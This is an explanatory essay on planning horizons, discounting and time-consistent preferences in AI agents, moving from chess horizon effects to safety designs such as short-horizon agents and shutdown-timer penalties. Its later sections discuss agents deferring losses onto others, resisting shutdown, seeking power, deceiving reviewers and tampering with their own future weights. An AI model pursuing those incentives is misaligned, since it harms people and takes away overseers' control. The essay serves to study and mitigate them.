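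Suppose a program searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Sacrificing a rook would delay that loss until the eighth, beyond the end of its search. The sacrifice therefore appears to save the queen, and the program gives up the rook and later loses both. A program that searched only five half-moves would do better, because it would not detect the threat and would lose only the queen. One that searched eight could also keep the rook, because it could find that the sacrifice only delays the loss.

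ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which black pawns are about to trap a white bishop. A human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. An early program that looked about three half-moves ahead could misjudge the position, because any move that forces a reply uses up two half-moves and can push the capture beyond the search depth. Programmers reduce the problem by extending the search through captures and checks until the position is calm enough to score.

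Pushing a loss past the cutoff is a mistake for the chess program, because its goal is to win the whole game, but a gain for an agent whose goal stops at T. Suppose the worker has T = 5 and expects a fine of 4 on its fifth step. It can spend one unpaid step now to postpone the fine to the sixth. Postponing costs 1 and saves 4, so the worker does it, even if the fine grows to 400 in the meantime. A deeper search would not change the worker's choice, because the worker already knows about the larger fine and gives it no weight.

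#### Planning with an inaccurate model

So far the agents have known what their actions lead to. When an agent has to estimate this from limited data, it can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one that matters. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in a small sample for real patterns.

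A discount factor can set the planning horizon in place of a hard cutoff. A factor of γ gives a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.99 gives about 100 steps. The designers judge the agent by a fixed factor, γ_eval, but the agent may plan with a smaller one.

At γ = 0, the best policy depends only on immediate rewards. If the agent knows those rewards, errors about where its actions lead cannot affect its choice. Jiang and colleagues prove that as γ rises, the set of policies that could be best under some belief about where actions lead never shrinks. Barring ties, the set starts with a single policy. If some state's best reward is below the highest available, the set eventually reaches at least A^(S − 2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidates, it is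 more likely that one looks best only because of a fluke in the data.

They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses by planning this way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ log(2SAN/δ) / 2n ]

where R is the largest possible reward, N the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. The first term is the cost of shortsightedness, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the cost of errors in the model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data. The limit is therefore usually lowest at some horizon in between, and that horizon gets longer as n increases.

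Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions. As they raised γ, the policy kept looking better in the agent's estimated model, but in the true environment it got better and then worse. With more data, the turning point came at a higher γ. *POMRL* (2022) reports the same tendency for agents that learn a series of related tasks, using between 5 and 50 samples per task.

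*HaM-World* shows how large the effect can be when a robot planner has a hard limit on search depth. The planner's best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four test tasks. At 20 steps, it performed between 8.8% and 85.8% worse on three of the tasks than at the standard depth of six, although each decision took more than three times as long. When the model is accurate, a short planning horizon brings no such benefit, and the planner only loses by ignoring later rewards. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, relates the size of that loss to features of the rewards and of how actions change the state.

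In these studies, the agent has a long-term goal but plans only a short way ahead. Limiting lookahead can improve performance, which gives designers a reason to do it that is unrelated to safety. That reason weakens as the agent's predictions become more accurate, so a developer who kept the planning horizon short for performance would then have grounds to extend it.

### Capped losses and the appetite for risk

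Changing T can also change how much risk an agent takes. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. Any loss beyond the budget falls on someone else, so the agent does not count it.

One example is a coin game with a starting budget of $1. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Gold's average payoff is $0, so there would be no reason to choose it without the cap on losses, which stops the budget from falling below $0. With $1 and one round left, gold leads to $11 or $0, an average of $5.50, while silver leads to $2.

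Backward induction extends this to longer games. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, giving $11 compared with $10 for gold, because an agent that goes broke in the first round misses many rounds of safe income.

A second example has an AI assistant whose budget is a user's goodwill. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The user leaves if the total reaches zero. The assistant has three options:

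- Asking for more detail always leaves the user neutral, so it earns 1 point.
- A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and dissatisfies them otherwise, for an average of 7.
- An extremely detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied otherwise, for an average of 4.5.

The moderate answer has the best average. But if the assistant has 10 points of goodwill and one step left, it counts every loss as 10. The moderate answer is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the extreme one 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. When goodwill is low, a long enough horizon reverses this preference. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the agent stopped choosing the risky action somewhere between T = 100 and T = 200. If the budget is large enough to absorb any run of losses, the agent chooses the action with the best average at any horizon.

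A heavier penalty does not solve the problem. If the penalty for the worst outcome were 1,000 points instead of 100, an assistant with 10 points would still count it as a loss of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer has to raise the reward for outcomes that the risky action cannot produce, which is impossible if every alternative can lead to the same outcomes. The designer could also lengthen the horizon, though in the assistant's case this would take a hundred steps or more.

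Five language models of the time also played the coin game. When told to take as long as they needed, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both games. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly.

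Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. In the ten-round game, Gemini reached the right answer through a faulty written calculation that left out the cap on losses. The three-round result is more informative because a model has to notice the cap to prefer gold. It suggests that better reasoning can make an agent with a short horizon more reckless, since it takes some skill to see that the losses will fall on someone else.

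A long horizon can make the agent too cautious. When its budget is low and many steps remain, it prefers the action most likely to keep it going, even if another action has a higher average reward. The more future reward it has to protect, the smaller the improvement in its chance of survival needed to change its choice. The assistant with little goodwill would keep asking for more detail and put off the answer the user came for, because questions never drive the user away.

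## Fixed deadlines, moving windows and discounting

A cutoff of T steps determines which rewards an agent counts at one moment, but an agent that acts repeatedly must count again at every step. With a fixed deadline, the cutoff stays at one calendar step, as it does for a contractor whose job ends on the 30th, so the agent plans over fewer steps as the deadline approaches. With a moving window, the cutoff stays T steps ahead, as it does for a manager who always plans the coming week. Both agents may count the same rewards and choose the same action at the first step, but their choices can diverge completely from the second step on. Discounting gives later rewards less and less weight but never cuts them off.

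### Weights on future rewards

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe all of these agents with one device. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. At step k, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

d(k, k) r(k) + d(k, k + 1) r(k + 1) + d(k, k + 2) r(k + 2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at calendar step t, so r(1) is the first reward the agent ever gets, whatever step it has now reached. The weights are:

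- fixed deadline at step m: d(k, t) = 1 if t ≤ m, otherwise 0
- moving window of T steps: d(k, t) = 1 if t − k < T, otherwise 0
- geometric discounting: d(k, t) = γ^t

Unlike the earlier formulas, γ^t does not give the present reward a weight of 1. The difference doesn't matter, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which policy is best.

| Weight on the reward at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
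|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline at step 3, seen from step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline at step 3, seen from step 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of 3 steps, seen from step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of 3 steps, seen from step 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| γ = 0.9, seen from step 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| γ = 0.9, seen from step 2 | – | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Only the moving window's weights change between step 1 and step 2, as the agent's weight on the reward at step 4 rises from zero to full.

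### The agent that never leaves

Lattimore and Hutter show how that change can affect an agent that chooses at every step whether to wait or leave. Waiting gives no reward. Leaving gives one reward, after which the agent receives no more. The reward for leaving at step n is n/(n + 1), so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3.

An agent with a moving window of two steps can leave at step 1 for a reward of 1/2 or at step 2 for 2/3, so it waits, intending to leave at step 2. At step 2, its window also includes step 3, where leaving gives 3/4, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent always plans to leave at the next step and never receives anything. A greedy agent, with a window of one step, would do better by taking the 1/2 at step 1.

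The agent earns zero here with any moving window of two steps or more, so lengthening the window doesn't help. With T = 100, the agent plans at step 1 to leave at step 100, and at step 2 it plans to leave at step 101.

An agent with a fixed deadline at step 100 starts with the same plan as the agent with a moving 100-step window. At step 2, the fixed-deadline agent still gives no weight to leaving at step 101, so it keeps its plan. It leaves at step 100 and collects 100/101.

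A geometric discounter also leaves, but earlier. For γ = 0.9, leaving at step n is worth 0.9^n × n/(n + 1), which comes to 0.450, 0.540, 0.547 and 0.525 for the first four steps. The best plan is to leave at step 3, and this is still true at steps 2 and 3 because the agent is comparing the same numbers. Each step of delay reduces the value by 10%, so waiting is better only if the reward grows by more than about 11%. It grows by 12.5% from step 2 to step 3 and by only 6.7% from step 3 to step 4.

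Tannira and Bettencourt's *Why wait?* (2026) states this as a general rule: an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. The rule also shows that a consistent agent can still act senselessly. If the reward doubles at every step, an agent with γ = 0.9 never changes its plan to wait, so it never collects anything. Lattimore and Hutter's agents avoid this problem because their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and so can't keep doubling.

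The opposite holds for losses. As Tannira and Bettencourt point out, an agent that discounts at a constant rate postpones a mounting loss forever if the loss grows more slowly than the discounting shrinks it, which they compare to runaway debt. With γ = 0.9, the agent keeps postponing a loss that grows by 5% per step but immediately accepts one that grows by 20%. An agent with a moving window, like the worker who put off its fine, will push either loss past the edge of its window whenever it gives up little by doing so.

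### Which weights keep a plan stable

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem says exactly which weights are time-consistent. They are the ones for which, at every step k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t ≥ k

So a later step may scale all the remaining weights up or down together, but it may not change their proportions.

Such weights are consistent because scaling them never changes which policy is best. For the converse, suppose the proportions do change. At step 1 the agent values a reward at step 20 half as much as the same reward at step 10, and at step 5 it values it 80% as much. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 0.6 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 20. At step 1 it prefers the earlier reward, because the later one is worth only 0.5 to it in step-10 terms. At step 5 it prefers the later reward, which is now worth 0.8. The agent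 has changed its plan only because time has passed. Whenever two proportions differ, we can produce the same reversal by choosing two rewards whose ratio lies between them.

By the theorem, weights are consistent if they are set once for each calendar step and never revised. A fixed deadline meets this condition, with a weight of one for each step up to m and zero for each step after it.

Many designers would prefer weights that move with the agent and depend only on the delay, written w(0), w(1), w(2) and so on. The reward at step t then has weight w(t − 1) at step 1 and weight w(t − 2) at step 2. Consistency requires w(t − 2) = α × w(t − 1), with the same α for every t from 2 onward. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by 1/α, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α. The economist Robert Strotz reached this result in 1955.

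A moving window of two or more steps fails the test. Its first two weights are equal, which would make γ equal to 1, but the weights drop to zero after T steps. Strictly speaking, the greedy agent fails the test too, because it gives the reward at step 2 no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2. But at step 1 it has no preference about what happens at step 2, so it has no plan to abandon.

A designer who wants a hard cutoff beyond the first reward has to choose between a fixed deadline and a moving window. The agent keeps to its plans under a fixed deadline, but someone has to set the date. A moving window avoids this, but the agent may abandon its plans. Geometric weights are the only ones that depend solely on a reward's delay and keep the agent's plans consistent, but they never reach zero unless γ is zero.

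Hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to model people, is inconsistent too, like the moving window. It gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + κ × delay), where κ sets how impatient the person is. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) work out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with κ = 1, the first step of delay cuts the weight by half, while the tenth cuts it by only an eleventh. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

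The harm from inconsistency depends on how much the weights shift. Lattimore and Hutter measure this harm as regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned, judged by its weights at step 1, if it had stuck to its first plan. They prove that the regret is at most about the sum of all the changes in the weights from one step to the next. For a plain moving window, one weight jumps from 0 to 1 at every step, so the sum keeps growing and the bound doesn't guarantee that the regret stays small.

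The limit is small, however, if the weights inside the window are geometric and the window is long. If the agent discounts with γ and ignores everything more than H steps ahead, the limit is at most 2γ^H times the largest return the agent could get. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, that is less than 0.01% of the largest return.

Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely have serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few games reward endless postponement. Model predictive controllers also plan over a moving window, but a terminal cost lets them account for what happens after the window ends.

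### Procrastination in simulation

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave simulated agents a choice of this kind in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. At each step, an agent could take a reward of 4, which sent it back to the start, or move towards a reward of 1,000. Reaching the larger reward took six moves in a row, and the first five gave no reward. The agents had an exact model of their environment, so any odd behaviour had to come from the weights or from the planning algorithm, which only approximated the best plan. Over 200 steps, an agent that always went for the larger reward earned 33,000, and one that always took the smaller reward earned 792.

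The geometric agents always kept to the plan they had made a step earlier. They took the small reward every time when γ was 0.4 or less and went for the prize every time when it was 0.6 or more. At γ = 0.5 they sometimes chose one and sometimes the other, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to the approximate planner.

At each of the 200 steps, one hyperbolic agent, with κ = 1.8, planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then make the six moves to the prize. It never made the first of those moves, and it finished with 792. The other ten values of κ that Lamont and colleagues tried produced no inconsistent actions. That is plausible, since an agent procrastinates in this world only if one more small reward just outweighs delaying the prize by one step.

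The specific value of κ isn't very reliable. Under the paper's formula, an agent with κ = 1.8 should set off at once, because doing so is worth 1,000/10 = 100, while taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89. With κ = 10, the same formula does produce procrastination, because setting off at once is worth about 19.6 and taking the 4 first is worth about 20.4. So the behaviour is real, but the run doesn't establish the value of κ at which it begins.

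Lamont and colleagues also tried "power" discounting, in which the reward at calendar step t has the weight t^−β. The agent never revises these weights, so the discounting is time-consistent, but the agent becomes more far-sighted over time. If β = 1, a reward five steps away counts a sixth as much as an immediate one when the agent is at step 1, and 95% as much when it is at step 100. The simulated agent, with β = 1.01, took the small reward for about 100 steps, then sometimes collected the prize, and eventually went only for the prize.

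Here too the timing doesn't follow from the printed formula, under which the agent should head for the prize from the start. With β = 4, however, the formula does give an agent that takes the small reward twice and heads for the prize from the third step on. Someone who saw only the first two steps would think the agent was greedy, even though its goal and weights stay the same throughout.

### When the agent knows it will change its mind

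An agent with inconsistent weights may foresee that it will abandon its plan. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the example of a gym membership to distinguish three ways of acting. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit of 30 arrives one step later. Going home gives 0. The agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, so its weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

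Before buying the membership, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

- A *resolute* agent sticks to the weights it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A *naive* agent makes the best plan by its present weights at every step and assumes it will carry the plan out. It buys the membership and then goes home.
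- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and takes that as given. It doesn't buy the membership, because it knows it would waste it.

With geometric discounting, Skalse and Abate prove, all three behave identically.

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent that never leaves is naive. A resolute agent with the same two-step window would leave at step 2 and collect 2/3, because it would keep using the weights from step 1. Its moving window would in effect become a fixed deadline at step 2.

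Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated case as a game with a different player at each step. The current player should wait if the next player is going to leave, because the larger reward then falls within its window. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting and should leave now. The two stable arrangements are therefore leaving on every odd step, which earns 1/2, and leaving on every even step, which earns 2/3. The player at step 1 moves first, so it can choose the better arrangement by waiting, but even a sophisticated agent with this window never gets 3/4.

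They prove that at least one stable arrangement always exists under their assumptions. There may be several with different returns, and they see no settled way for the players to choose one. They consider this another reason to use consistent weights.

Foresight can also make an agent settle for less. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a reward worth 8 by its present weights, or go on to a second choice between options worth 9 and 5 by those same weights. Its weights will change at the next step, and it will then pick the option now worth 5, so it should take the 8. It would also make sense to give up as much as 1 to guarantee that it later picks the option worth 9, and Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent about to become short-sighted may gain from binding itself like this. For a software agent, that could mean interfering with its own later weights, which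 its designers may have chosen for a reason.

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies agents that must decide when to stop. It finds that naive agents come to act like sophisticated ones after several rounds of observing their actual behavior and taking it into account.

Moghimi and colleagues applied the resolute approach to reinforcement learning. Their agents keep the weights from the first step and learn a policy that depends on the time as well as the state, because a resolute agent may have to act differently in the same state at different times. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues used hyperbolic weights with one policy for all times. The time-dependent version earned higher returns than this method, including on Atari games.

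### Near the deadline

An agent with a fixed deadline sticks to its plan, but what it plans to do depends on how much time is left. In the earlier worker example, with the machine but without the output counter, a worker with a deadline at step 14 builds the machine at once. If the machine breaks down beyond repair with five steps left, the worker doesn't replace it, because building one is worthwhile only when more than six steps remain. A worker with a moving window of seven steps would replace it every time.

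Suppose also that a buyer will pay 3 for the machine at any step, in place of that step's output. The worker with the deadline sells the machine at step 14, since 3 is more than the 2 it would earn by running the machine, and nothing after that step counts. The worker with the moving window also plans to sell, at the last step of its window, but that step keeps moving ahead, so it never sells. Postponing in this way ruined the agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example, but here it benefits the factory.

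Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment and favours the simpler ones. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gives an extreme example of the end effect. An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday. Work brings no reward, and each day of holiday brings a reward of 1. If the agent lives for 110 days, the best plan is to work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off, so all the investment comes at the start. Repeating a cycle of two days of work and four of holiday would give only about 73 days of holiday.

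Nothing that happens after the deadline matters to the agent, even at the beginning of its life. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give their agents a fixed lifetime for consistency, and remark that such an agent does not care what happens afterwards. The factory may need the machine at step 15, but that gives the worker no reason to keep it. If the worker is still running at step 15, every policy has value zero, so its goal gives it no reason to do one thing instead of another. A designer might therefore want a shutdown timer to go off at the deadline.

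End effects depend on the agent knowing when the end will come. Suppose instead that at every step it has a probability γ of surviving to the next one. It then survives to collect a reward n steps away with probability γ^n, so an agent that adds up its expected rewards behaves exactly like a geometric discounter. As long as it survives, its prospects look the same at every step, so it has no final stretch in which to stop investing. It also has no fixed last step, so its plans could again be of any length.

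### How a discount differs from a cutoff

The usual "effective horizon" of a discounting agent is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This is the sum of the weights on all rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so the agent gives the future the same total weight as one that counts 100 rewards in full and ignores the rest. The effective horizon is not a cutoff, though, because discounting spreads that weight over an unlimited number of steps. The share that falls after the first n steps is γ^n, so for γ = 0.99 about 37% of the weight (0.99^100) lies beyond the effective horizon.

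Other definitions of the horizon give different numbers. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps needed to cover half the weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) lets the share vary and counts the steps until at most a fraction η of the weight remains.

| γ | Steps that hold half the weight | 1/(1 − γ) | Weight beyond 1/(1 − γ) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
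|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 |

Depending on the definition, the same agent with γ = 0.99 looks 69, 100 or 459 steps ahead.

Treating a discount as a cutoff is safe if the cutoff is late enough and the rewards have a limit. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, use such an approximation in a proof. If the discounted return always lies between 0 and V_max, cutting it off after H steps loses at most γ^H × V_max. To keep the loss below ε/4, where ε is the error they can tolerate, they set

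H = 1/(1 − γ) × ln(4V_max/ε), rounded up

With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 per step (so V_max = 100) and ε = 1, this gives 600 steps, six times the usual effective horizon of 100. A cutoff at 100 steps could lose up to 37 of the 100 points of discounted reward.

If rewards have no upper limit, a discounting agent can't safely ignore rewards beyond any given step. With γ = 0.99, a prize 10,000 steps away has a weight of about 2 × 10^−44, so a prize of 10^46 is worth about 225 to the agent now. That is more than twice the value of an endless supply of rewards of 1. Holtman's prize of 10^10000 works in the same way. An agent with a hard cutoff before step 10,000 gives a prize at that step no value, however large it is.

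A designer who keeps every reward between 0 and 1 can make discounting much closer to a cutoff. With γ = 0.99, all rewards more than 1,000 steps ahead are worth at most 0.0043 in total, less than half a percent of a single full reward now. The agent won't give up much for those rewards, but they can still affect its choice between options that are otherwise equal. Suppose two ways of doing a task earn the same reward for 1,000 steps, and one also leaves the agent in control of some computers that will bring in more reward later. An agent with a cutoff at 1,000 steps is indifferent between them, while a discounting agent picks the one with the computers, however small the weight on later rewards, as long as it can work out the difference.

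### Hutter on choosing a horizon

A designer building an agent for one task can choose a horizon that suits it. Hutter could not do this for AIXI, which is meant to cope with any task, and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. In his later paper on discounting, he explains that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess.

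A fixed horizon is correct if the agent's lifetime is known. It usually isn't, partly because people decide how long to run a system based on how well it performs. Geometric discounting removes the fixed end date but introduces a time scale, 1/(1 − γ), and the choice of that scale is just as arbitrary.

**A horizon that grows with age** needs no such number in advance. If the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight lies within the next k steps, so an agent that has lived for 1,000 steps looks about 1,000 steps ahead. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years. Each weight is tied to a fixed time step, so the agent's preferences also stay consistent over time. But Hutter is uneasy about limiting an ideal agent's foresight from the outset, and setting the horizon to some multiple of the agent's age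 still requires a justification for the multiple.

He prefers weights of 2^−K(k), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. The resulting horizon grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. An agent with these weights would be far-sighted almost from the beginning, but nobody could compute the weights exactly.

**An infinite horizon** removes the need to choose a horizon length, but it can lead the agent to put off its reward forever. In the holiday example, the longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before its first holiday. As its lifetime goes to infinity, so does that first stretch of work, and the agent never takes a day off. Hutter sums this up as "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent in this example works every day. Maximising average reward per step doesn't solve the problem, because over an infinite life the average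 doesn't depend on what the agent does in any finite number of steps.

Hutter was undecided about how much the choice of horizon matters. The exact value might hardly matter as long as it was enormous, such as 2^(2^16) steps, or it might turn out to be a central problem for any AI that plans. He conjectured, but did not prove, that an infinite horizon would work in environments where early actions have less far-reaching effects on what is possible later. The question still comes up in this line of research. *A Model-Free Universal AI* extends its results from geometric discounting to other consistent weights, but only to ones that fall off faster than geometric weights do. These weights keep the effective horizon below a fixed limit at every age, so the results don't cover agents that look further ahead as they get older.

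## What a cutoff removes from an agent's incentives, and what it leaves

Hutter was reluctant to limit an ideal agent's foresight, but a designer who worries about safety may want exactly that limit. The argument for it runs as follows:

- Gaining power, resisting shutdown and deceiving overseers cost an agent something now and benefit it later.
- An agent with cutoff T gives no weight to benefits that arrive after T steps.
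- If the benefits arrive later than that, the agent has no reason to start.

The premise about weight is true by definition, provided that the cutoff limits the agent's goal and not just its search. The premise about timing depends on the circumstances. Hoarding enough computers to be safe from interference probably takes a long time, but lying to a reviewer who scores the work a minute later benefits the agent within that minute. A plan that is too slow for a cutoff can also fit inside it once the agent gets faster, as in the example of the worker with the output counter.

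A cutoff removes only instrumental incentives, meaning reasons to bring something about because it helps to obtain later reward, and only those whose reward comes after the cutoff. It doesn't change what the reward function rewards directly. It also gives the agent no reason to avoid anything, so an agent with no incentive to acquire a password for later use will still acquire it if that is the easiest way to do its task.

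### Holtman's short-horizon agent

Holtman turns the argument into a design. The "short time horizon" agent acts forever but plans only N steps ahead, so its planning window moves forward with each step. At each step, it models a future that ends after N steps, works out the best policy in that model and takes that policy's first action. Holtman calls this counterfactual planning, because the agent plans for an imaginary world that deliberately differs from the real one.

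Holtman expects the agent to be easier to oversee because it never starts a plan to build new capabilities whose benefits come only after more than N steps. That holds for planned investments, but the agent can still gain capabilities gradually if each gain is worth the effort within N steps. An overseer needs to look only N steps ahead to understand why the agent acted, but may have to look much further to see what the action will lead to.

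Holtman argues that a cutoff also makes the reward function easier to write, since a wrong stance on events that can only happen in the far future has no immediate effect on safety. The mistake can still matter later, because the window moves forward with time. If the window is a week long and the event is ten years off, the designers have nearly ten years to correct the mistake before the agent acts on it. But a correct stance has no immediate effect either, so a huge penalty for a disaster ten years away doesn't change what the agent does this week, even if this week is the last chance to prevent it.

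Finally, short-sightedness is a weakness that people could exploit if they ever had to fight the agent. For example, they could offer it a small reward for setting an irreversible timer that cuts its own power just after the window ends. The agent would accept, even knowing what the timer does. This helps only if the agent can't win the fight within N steps.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

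How much a cutoff removes depends on how strongly a far-sighted agent would seek power without it. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the first formal theory of this tendency. It defines the power of a state as the best return an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions, excluding the current state's reward and scaled to an amount per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent is stuck with a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

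Turner and colleagues make claims about "most" goals by taking a reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. An action tends to be optimal if it is better than the alternative in at least as many shuffles as it is worse. Suppose one action leads to the same options as the other, apart from the labels on the states, plus some extra ones. That action then leads to more states that could receive high rewards, so it tends to be optimal.

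Their result about keeping options open covers every discount factor, but when γ = 0, optimal policies may be no more likely to keep options open than to close them off. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward of the next state, and if all states draw their rewards from the same distribution, a state that leads to many others is no more likely to have a high reward than a dead end. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, optimal policies are more likely to keep options open, as long as the extra options are sometimes worth choosing. Their result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an infinite run, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. For γ close to 1, they conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

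A small example shows the effect of a hard cutoff. An agent can switch off for good or enter a hall, from which it must go on to one of nine rooms and stay there. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, which the agent knows and receives at every step it spends there. Switching off gives the same reward T times. Entering the hall gives the hall's reward once, 0.5 on average, and then the best room's reward T − 1 times, 0.9 on average. The chance that switching off is the better choice is therefore

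1 − [0.5 + 0.9(T − 1)] / T = 0.1 + 0.4/T

| T | Chance that switching off is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 10.4% |

The greedy agent has no preference on average, but an agent with T = 10 avoids shutdown almost as often as one with T = 100. A cutoff of 10 barely reduces shutdown avoidance here because the rooms are only one step beyond the hall. If the hall were a corridor ten steps long, the agent with T = 10 would have a 50% chance of choosing shutdown, like the greedy agent, and the chance would fall to 14% only at T = 100. The cutoff's effect depends on how T compares with the time the agent needs to reach its extra options.

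Turner and colleagues give an example with three actions, one of which is shutdown. A greedy agent with random rewards would therefore choose shutdown a third of the time. For an agent that maximises average reward, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shuffles of any reward function, because shutdown is only one of the four places where the agent could stay permanently.

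Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't show that AI systems would disempower humanity. Power in this sense means only that an agent is well placed to reach its goals, whether those are saving the whales or drinking green tea. Wanting to stay on is also very different from wanting to control everyone else. People find money useful for many of their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

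Thorstad also gives a counterexample to the counting argument. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we object that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as roughly the same, we give up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

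This is a good objection to conclusions drawn from the theorems alone. Turner and colleagues note that designers don't pick reward functions at random, and that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking disempowers others. But the argument for a cutoff doesn't depend on how many reward functions make power useful. If power would help an agent with a particular goal, but only after T, the cutoff removes that incentive to seek it, however rare such goals are. If Thorstad is right, there are fewer such incentives for the cutoff to remove.

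### A shutdown timer

Once its deadline has passed, an agent has no reason either to keep running or to stop. A designer can give it a reason to stop by adding a final reward. Suppose the task lasts n steps and the reward for each step lies between L and H. The final reward is 0 if the agent is off by then and −C × n × (H − L) if it is still running, where the designer chooses C > 1. An agent that maximises the total reward will shut down on time with probability at least 1 − 1/C, provided that some policy is certain to shut down on time.

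To prove it, let p be the probability that the best policy ends with the agent off. Its task rewards add up to at most nH, so its expected total is at most

nH − (1 − p) × C × n(H − L)

A policy that is certain to shut down pays no penalty and gets at least nL. The best policy can't do worse than that, so

nH − (1 − p) × C × n(H − L) ≥ nL

Moving nL to the left and dividing by n(H − L) gives (1 − p) × C ≤ 1, so p is at least 1 − 1/C.

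For example, a robot might fold laundry for ten minutes, with one step per minute and a reward between 0 and 1 for each step. If C = 100, the penalty for running past the cutoff is 1,000, and the robot shuts down on time with a probability of at least 99%. A 2% chance of running past the cutoff would lower its expected score by 20 points, twice the maximum reward for folding the laundry.

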